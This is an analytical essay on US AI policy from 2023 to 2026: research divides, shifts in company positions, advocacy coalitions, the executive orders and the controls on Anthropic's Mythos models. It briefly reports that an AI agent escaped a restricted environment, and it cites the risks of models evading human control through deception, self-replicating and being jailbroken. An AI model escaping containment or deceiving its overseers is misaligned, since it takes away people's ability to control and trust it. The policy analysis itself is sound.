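People who want more regulation have argued for years about which harms should come first. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that AI ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from future capabilities. In their view, this divide affects which risks governments and companies prioritise.

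Critics who focus on present harms say the safety agenda draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of six years of published papers, found that safety research had grown from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtaken ethics research. None of the 2,182 safety papers it examined named Black or African-diaspora communities. This supports the complaint that a field can claim to protect everyone without studying who is most exposed. The study does not show that safety research displaced ethics research, since both could have grown, or that the same neglect affects legislation.

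The safety side argues that if regulators concentrate on present harms and wait until a harm is documented, they may be too late to prevent one that is sudden or irreversible. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, one supporter argued for building the tools to slow the riskiest capabilities "before we need them". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about how slowly institutions act, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

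Some sceptics reject the safety side's premise as well as its priorities. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, gives the example of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and consider bias, fraud and corporate concentration more pressing than superintelligence. This part of the dispute is about how capable AI will become and how much time society will have to adapt, so evidence about discrimination will not settle it.

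*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers mostly worked with others in their own field and that the links between the fields were fragile. This makes the learning between opponents that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith describe less likely, at least in universities. Campaigners can still work together without co-writing papers.

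Tran argues that these divisions have often stalled regulation and left accelerationists unopposed. The essay's main example, California's SB 1047, fits that claim poorly because the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. There is better evidence that the two sides cooperate. Both opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and both found something they wanted in SB 53, which combined disclosure about catastrophic risk with protection for whistleblowers. A bill can cover two kinds of harm, so lawmakers have to choose between them less often than research funders do.

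### The split among developers

In a 2025 comment to the White House, OpenAI warned against "layers of laws and bureaucracy". By 9 September 2026, it was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and backing state laws in the meantime. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed four more California bills for the company. They cover AI auditors, independent safety assessors, children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

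That same month, Amodei published his first proposal for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that over the past few months he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

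- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or halt training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors, so that AI could not improve itself without human involvement.
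- The law would moderate the pace of progress across the whole industry.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. A laboratory could pass each threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is, on average, when predicting the next word of a text, so a lower score is better. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

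Both companies could point to delays they had already accepted. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it had suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. According to a summary of Reuters' reporting in Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to the same summary, so investors do not seem to have expected the voluntary steps to harm the company much.

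Karpf had already argued for suspicion of Anthropic in September. The company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company has an obvious interest in deciding how fast all developers may proceed, since an equal slowdown would leave their ranking unchanged.

But by that reasoning, companies that are behind should object, and Altman and Musk did not. Perhaps they also gain, because Amodei wants strict export controls alongside domestic rules, and those controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Rules can also protect established companies from new ones, but Lehane proposed exempting startups and smaller developers. That would put most of the cost on OpenAI and its largest rivals.

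The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with either sincere belief or a wish to protect profits. Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, so a sincere believer would want a rule that binds every company. A company protecting its profits would also accept a wait only if its rivals had to wait too. The staff statement is somewhat better evidence of belief, since its signatories came from competing companies and many of them presumably own shares. Even so, they asked for tools to slow development, not for a slowdown.

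OpenAI appears to have changed its position more than Anthropic did. Amodei had argued for regulation before the US Senate in July 2023, and Anthropic called for compulsory testing in its 2025 comment. His policy core seems to have stayed the same while his view of the right pace changed. OpenAI went from warning about regulation to requesting it in about eighteen months, which looks more like a change of policy core, although it has wanted national rules throughout. Beliefs and commercial interest probably both contributed. OpenAI's shift gives some support to the prediction that companies change position more easily than campaign groups do. The shift came before the November 2026 midterm elections, so the company was not simply adapting to the Democrats' victory, though it may have expected it.

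Other companies have not followed Amodei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed him all year on China and open models, according to Parekh's next issue (2026). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei also differs from the safety coalition in calling a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

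### Parents, unions and churches

In 2026, demand for AI rules spread well beyond groups that specialised in AI. In March, conservative and child-safety groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants "common-sense" limits on AI and opposes federal plans to eliminate state protections. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the alliance's members. These groups were ready to oppose a Republican White House that had just published a light-touch framework for AI.

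*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published the same month, brought together a wider range of groups. It was written in a series of workshops and ratified at a meeting in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its 33 principles include legal liability for developers, labels on AI-generated content, a ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. Individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

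Large membership bodies, such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, matter more than the length of the list of endorsers because they can mobilise members in workplaces and districts where AI safety groups have few supporters. The list's length proves little, since it includes a travel website and repeats several organisations. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, also noted that some of the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

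On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. In the letter, which is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they made three main requests: binding safety standards for advanced AI set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory audits of the models by independent evaluators, and a federal minimum set by Congress that states would be free to go beyond. They mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only as a further measure that deserved attention.

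| Kind of group | Alliance for a Better Future (members Axios names) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (examples) | Letter to Senate leaders (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | None | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Encode | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode |
| Consumer and democracy | None | Public Citizen, Common Cause | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports |
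| Children and young people | National Center on Sexual Exploitation | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
| Unions | None | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | None |
| Religious and conservative | Heritage Foundation, Family Policy Alliance, Institute for Family Studies | Congress of Christian Leaders, Institute for Family Studies | Institute for Family Studies |

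### Coalition or temporary alliance?

The signatories of the Senate letter come close to meeting the strict definition. They all signed a statement that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Groups such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies thereby publicly adopted the safety coalition's central belief, rather than just supporting one of its bills. Ten of the 20 organisations, counting sister organisations, also endorsed the declaration, which is evidence of continuing coordination.

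The wider group looks more like an alliance. Tran borrows the historian Thomas Sugrue's idea of "unlikely coalitions", whose members share a stake in a crisis but not an ideology. The declaration's supporters agree that AI companies have too much power, but they give different reasons. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the family, while unions have jobs to protect. Such differences in deep core beliefs need not break up a coalition if its members agree on policy. But no union signed the letter, which focused on frontier models and barely mentioned work.

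Most of the civil-rights coalition has also stayed out. Neither the Leadership Conference nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation endorsed the declaration or signed the letter. The two coalitions' old dispute over priorities has narrowed but not ended. The consumer and democracy groups that signed the letter link the two coalitions, but the letter contains no request for bias audits.

Party politics could also divide the newer partners. In October 2026, Guardrails Action and progressive groups threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Conservative family groups may find it awkward to work with organisations that campaign against Republicans.

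A harder test would be a federal bill that gave parents strong protections for their children but overrode state laws on frontier models. The child-safety and religious groups would get much of what they entered AI policy to win, while the AI safety groups would lose the state rules they had helped to pass. If both sides rejected such a bill, that would be good evidence that they are a coalition.

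## Why did the United States drop Biden-era AI rules in 2025?

Under President Biden, the civil-rights and safety coalitions both obtained AI rules from the White House that they had not obtained from Congress. In 2025 President Trump cancelled some of these rules and kept others. The rules he kept are more useful evidence about causes, because almost every theory predicts that a new president will cancel some of a rival's orders, but few can explain why he kept particular rules.

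### Two coalitions gain ground

The civil-rights coalition had the earlier success. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles for automated systems: safety and effectiveness, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The Blueprint was not binding, but it gave officials a list of safeguards they could later turn into rules.

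In 2023 attention moved to catastrophic risk. That July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to test their models before release and share information about dangers. The AI Now Institute, a research group wary of the large technology companies, and other critics of the safety agenda disliked this shift. Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder version of their complaint in London on 1 November, calling AI's existential threats profound but adding that other threats were already hurting people.

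Two days earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which gave something to each group. The 36-page order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers topics from biological weapons to tenant screening.

The safety coalition's main gain was the reporting duty in section 4.2. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Those tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or replicate itself. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception, which is close to the safety coalition's central fear.

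Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, so the government would know who owned the machines as well as who was training the models. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or about 12 days, to train a model at the general threshold.

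Section 7 was for the civil-rights coalition and consisted mostly of reports and guidance. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing, and the Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. On lending, the order only encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring companies to check their models for bias.

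The civil-rights coalition gained more from section 10, on the government's own use of AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. These included reducing algorithmic discrimination, telling people when agencies use AI, and letting a human reconsider adverse decisions. Section 10 cites the Blueprint as a source for these practices, which is smoking-gun evidence that the Blueprint shaped the order. As multiple streams theory predicts, the proposal existed before the opportunity to adopt it. The citation does not show that campaign groups caused either document, since the officials who wrote them may have shared the groups' beliefs from the start.

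### An agenda built around competition

These gains rested on a federal strategy that had other priorities. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded about 2,300 pages from 63 federal AI documents published between 2016 and 2020. Ethics came up in 57 of them, almost as many as innovation (59) and far more than geopolitics (37). But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, compared with 12 for ethics and four for geopolitics.

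Ethics also received less attention as the documents moved from mission statements to action. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. The four most common kinds of solution were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and worker training, which together made up 53% of solutions. About 96% of the events cited concerned matters such as technical advances and military competition. The documents rarely mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests.

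Officials often justified ethical measures by their usefulness, arguing for instance that people would adopt AI sooner if they trusted it. Schiff concludes that ethics had been added to a traditional strategy of economic and geopolitical competition without fundamentally changing it. The study suggests this was because officials favoured problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and because demands to reduce structural inequality may have gone beyond what they would accept. Another reason it suggests is that agencies interpreted ethics within their usual remits, so the road safety agency considered crashes but not inequality.

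One researcher classified all the paragraphs, and no second coder checked the results. The documents come mainly from the executive branch and predate Biden's presidency. Still, if ethics remained a layer on top of the strategy under Biden, a later government could remove that layer and leave the strategy intact. Safeguards that helped agencies adopt AI would then be more likely to survive than those meant mainly to ensure fairness.

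### From pledge to revocation

Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, about a month after it was issued. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. They favoured AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". The same month, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, endorsed Trump. After the election, David Sacks, another investor, became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

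Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 items in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The reasons given are diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", none of which concerns AI.

Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and echoed the platform's phrase about human flourishing. The order required Sacks and two other senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new aim. It also required OMB to revise, rather than scrap, its memos on agencies' use of AI.

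The revised memos came out in April. In June the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The plan said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, in case they burdened AI innovation, and told the government's standards agency, NIST, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

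The same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. One example it gives of biased AI is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in generated images. The order covers only government purchases. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), but a vendor that breaks the contract may have to pay for the model's removal. An administration committed to deregulation thus added a duty for AI companies, directed against the kind of fairness adjustments that civil-rights groups had sought.

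### What survived

| Biden-era measure | Coalition it mainly served | Fate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from frontier developers | Safety, national security | Dropped |
| Voluntary government testing of models | Safety, national security | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Testing, impact assessments and human review for agencies' riskiest AI | Civil rights | Kept |
| Equity assessments, action against algorithmic discrimination, notice and opt-outs in agencies' use of AI | Civil rights | Dropped |
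| Chief AI officers, governance boards and public lists of agencies' AI | Several | Kept |

The April memo replaced Biden's separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact". According to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025), the new category still covers decisions about housing, credit, insurance and jobs. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) lists six practices that agencies must follow for these systems, including testing before use, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring and timely human review. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must also stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements, and must publish any waivers they grant.

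Observers disagree about how much the memos' safeguards protect people. The German Marshall Fund and Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines* both found much of the earlier framework intact. The Federation of American Scientists also saw similarities but called the new model more flexible and more dependent on each agency. The AI Now Institute thinks the memos do little to hold anyone accountable and mainly speed up purchasing. On paper, the safeguards are specific enough to take seriously, but because each agency applies them to itself and waivers are available, they could offer little protection when an agency is in a hurry.

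Renaming the AI Safety Institute caused a similar argument. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had an interest in making the institute look secure. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

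The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) supports MacKenzie's account of the institute's methods and Carvao's account of its purpose. CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, much as the institute had with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. But it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

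### Election, image, law or lobbying?

The change of government best explains the revocation itself. It accounts for the date, and Trump had promised to revoke the order before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him and more than a year before the Chinese model DeepSeek alarmed American investors. The wording of the revocation also suggests that the AI order was revoked as part of a wider fight over diversity, borders and climate. The advocacy coalition framework treats a change of government as a shock from outside the policy subsystem. The episode also fits the framework's prediction that programmes tend to survive while their creators hold power, though a change of government is only a weak test of that prediction.

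Trump's supporters would say he revoked the order because it was overreach. Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defence supplies. He applied it to private companies' research because of what their models might one day do. In *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to treating developers as "guilty until proven innocent" and prefers transparency and targeted liability. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, also made a practical complaint in a White House (2025) announcement of the April memos, blaming "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

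The constitutional part of this argument is serious, since a president who can impose a reporting duty without Congress could impose heavier duties the same way. But section 4.2 only required companies to report and did not let the government block a model. Even the Action Plan said only that the order foreshadowed a burdensome regime. The timing also counts against overreach as the main motive, because Trump revoked Biden's order three days before asking officials to identify which measures taken under it were obstacles. When officials revised the rules for agencies, they kept impact assessments and testing, which are among the most laborious requirements.

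Another possible explanation is that AI's policy image changed, and policymakers came to see AI as a race with China. R Street contrasts a May 2023 Senate hearing, where senators and witnesses discussed licences and audits, with a May 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The contrast is real but exaggerated, because different committees held the hearings and control of the Senate had changed parties. The second hearing also took place months after the revocation, so it may reflect the new policy rather than its cause.

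The image of AI had already begun to change under Biden. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged investment in AI to strengthen the country against China. Biden still kept the reporting duty, so seeing AI as a race did not by itself make a government drop its rules.

The race with China helps explain which rules survived. The Action Plan supports testing American frontier models on the grounds that adversaries will soon have models with similar dangers. It also funds research into how models work and how to control them, because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Safety groups had wanted all three measures for different reasons.

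The reporting duty was easy to drop because it still depended on Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The rules for agencies had a stronger legal basis. A footnote in OMB's April memo links its requirements to two Acts of Congress and to an order on trustworthy AI that Trump signed in 2020. Revoking Biden's order left all three in place.

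But legal weakness alone cannot explain which policies the administration dropped. The AI Safety Institute survived under another name even though, as R Street notes, Congress had still not settled its formal powers. Trump could have closed it as easily as he ended the reporting duty, so the administration's preferences have to explain why he kept one and ended the other.

Those preferences may have come partly from lobbying. Technology investors gave Trump endorsements and money, and Sacks was one of the three advisers who led the review of Biden's measures. Sacks is also a host of the *All-In* podcast. The podcast co-hosted the event where the July orders were announced, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. The outcome also suited developers, because testing stayed voluntary and compulsory reporting ended.

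The large developers seem to have followed the government more than they led it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that regulation was essential, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The AI Now Institute and R Street, which agree on little else about AI policy, both link this shift to the change of power in Washington. AI Now also reports that much of the industry fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, so some of the opposition to binding rules predates the election. The investors probably had more influence than the developers, but mainly over what replaced Biden's order, because Trump had promised to revoke it before they publicly backed him. The order against "woke AI" is hard to credit to either group, since it gave vendors a new obligation.

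Of the four explanations, the election did most to cause the revocation, and the order's weak legal basis removed the obstacles. The new coalition's beliefs then largely determined which rules it dropped. Equity assessments conflicted with its campaign against diversity programmes, while it may have dropped notice and opt-out requirements simply because they slowed agencies down. This selection is close to what one would expect from Schiff's account of layering. The April memo's title also pairs innovation with "public trust", as Schiff found the older documents did.

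### Which coalition lost most?

The safety coalition arguably suffered the largest single loss when compulsory reporting ended. Reporting was the most important duty that Biden's order placed on AI developers, and nothing binding replaced it in 2025. The civil-rights coalition had less to lose in the private economy because its provisions there had been mostly guidance.

The civil-rights coalition still lost more overall than the safety coalition. The safety coalition kept government testing and gained federal support for research on controlling AI because the national-security coalition had its own uses for both. No powerful partner in the new administration needed equity assessments. Trump's officials also rejected more of the civil-rights coalition's beliefs. They accepted that frontier models could be dangerous and disagreed with the safety coalition about whether safety measures should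 be compulsory, but they saw efforts to correct bias as dangerous in themselves. The order against "woke AI" calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI". In January, Trump had already revoked Biden's two main orders on racial equity.

The coalition's remaining gains were procedural. Under the April 2025 memo, an agency that used AI to decide who got housing aid still had to test the system and let a rejected applicant appeal to a human. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* found that the memo dropped the equity and civil-rights requirements, so it no longer specifically required the agency to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

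## Why did the Trump administration return to reviewing AI models in 2026?

In January 2025 President Trump ended the requirement that AI developers report their safety tests to the government. By the end of June 2026 his administration had ordered a new review of frontier models, barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and reportedly asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its latest models. The change of government best explains the 2025 reversal, but it doesn't explain the return to reviewing models, because Trump was president for both.

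### Mythos and the first controls

David Sacks, the investor who had helped to review Biden's measures, stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let a small group of technology companies and banks use the model to repair their own systems first. O'Brien reports that soon afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks.

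The announcement roughly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, the potential harm was large, and the public heard about it early. Unusually, nobody had been hurt, and the news came from Anthropic, the company that had built the model, which chose when to announce it and how to describe it. Anthropic had commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its models were, but exaggeration can't fully explain the announcement. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Anthropic's model.

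The White House began controlling access to Mythos before it had a policy for doing so. According to press reports that Kahn cites, it stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving more companies access. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. The government paid less attention to OpenAI's programme, even though OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5 more freely than Anthropic was sharing Mythos.

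Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order, disagreeing about who should test the models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the job, since it already ran CAISI, the government's testing body. The intelligence agencies wanted it too, and could point out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. Meanwhile, Bessent's Treasury was leading much of the response to Mythos.

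They also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

### Who stopped the May order?

The draft that Trump planned to sign on 21 May was much milder than Hassett's idea. Under it, developers could choose to give national security agencies up to 90 days with their most advanced models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

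Part of Trump's base wanted more. That week over 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. A day after the planned signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such measures, and people readily agree to safety checks in the abstract, so the poll is weak evidence of how much these voters cared.

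Company executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony when Trump called it off. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Journalists' accounts agree on Sacks's role in changing his mind but differ on the role of others.

*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) sets out competing accounts of why Trump declined to sign the order. According to Politico, officials believed that Sacks supported it, but he began raising concerns the night before and called Trump on Thursday morning, which surprised White House staff. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called, and that the three men together convinced the president not to sign. Musk called this false and said "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg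 had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but its source said the order was delayed because Trump "just hates regulation".

Only a call made before Trump's decision could have caused it, and every account puts Sacks's call before the decision. The case for Musk's and Zuckerberg's influence depends on anonymous sources whom both sides have contradicted on the record. Musk and Meta had reasons to deny involvement, since testing was popular, and the officials who lost the argument had reasons to blame billionaires. Trump could have made up his mind partway through the period Axios gives, so the denials could be true even if all three conversations took place when Axios says they did.

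Semafor attributes the campaign's success to sympathisers inside the administration, including officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vice President Vance's staff. If that is right, the council was divided, since its director had just proposed licences.

According to press accounts, Sacks objected that the voluntary review would work like a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He accepted that fears about Mythos were legitimate, but said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. In his view, "doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy in Washington. He was close to accusing the safety coalition of acting like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who attach old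 proposals to new problems.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compared it with the leaked May draft and found the two nearly identical. Both open with the same language against burdensome regulation, set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and rule out compulsory licensing. The main change Lennett found was a shorter review period, cut from up to 90 days to up to 30.

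The press also reported several objections to the May draft. Comparing these objections with the signed text gives a rough idea of whose complaints had an effect.

| Objection to the May draft | Who raised it | Result in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days is too long | Technology companies, which wanted 14 | Cut to 30 days |
| A voluntary review could become compulsory | Sacks | No new protection beyond the draft's disclaimer |
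| It is unclear why the Treasury should lead on software flaws | A technology industry source | The Treasury still sets up the clearinghouse |
| Companies might be unable to share models with allied countries' testers during the review | The same source | Not addressed, though the wait is shorter |
| The order is unnecessary | Sacks, reportedly | Signed anyway |

Sacks delayed the order by twelve days and may have helped shorten the review. Companies had already been asking for a 14-day review before the order collapsed, however, so negotiators might have shortened it anyway. His main objection seems to have changed nothing. No wording could have fully met it, since any later president can replace an executive order.

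Trump's reasons for signing are less clear than his reasons for refusing earlier. The shorter period let him point to a concession, and his staff took care to describe the order narrowly. In a post that O'Brien quotes, the White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The problem that had prompted the order also remained, since more companies were likely to build models like Mythos.

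Reactions did not follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need for something it had hastily dismantled.

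Thierer was right at least about who gained authority. The White House text gives Commerce only a consultative role, while the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) chooses the models. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the criteria are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them. It also warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most companies join.

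### The factions

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration's camps as of October. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow model development or reduce competition.

Wiles's position was more limited than this suggests, given her rebuke to Hassett in May. She seems to have wanted reviews without licences, which is what the June order provides. Michael's position is harder to reconcile with the usual picture of a national-security coalition that favours control. But the coalition has always wanted both to stop a dangerous technology from spreading and to acquire it before China does. An intelligence agency worried about stolen or misused models can support a review, and a Pentagon official worried about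 falling behind can oppose one, while both still believe that AI is a strategic asset. The coalition's policy core therefore doesn't determine whether its members want the government to check models before release.

The industry coalition was just as divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to submit their models, supported the order. The order's best-documented opponent was Sacks, an investor.

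### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement. The company had just released two models, Fable 5 for the public and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to S&P Global (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU, which had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, lost it within days.

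Commerce could do this quickly because export law lets it send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for something the general rules don't restrict. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need their approval. The officials who had argued for weeks over a voluntary review therefore had no formal say over a binding restriction.

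The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Lutnick most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law. That law lets Commerce send letters about activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the department has often used it to stop sales of chip equipment to China. Just Security considers the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States. The letter's connection to weapons of mass destruction is also not obvious, since the reported concern was "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

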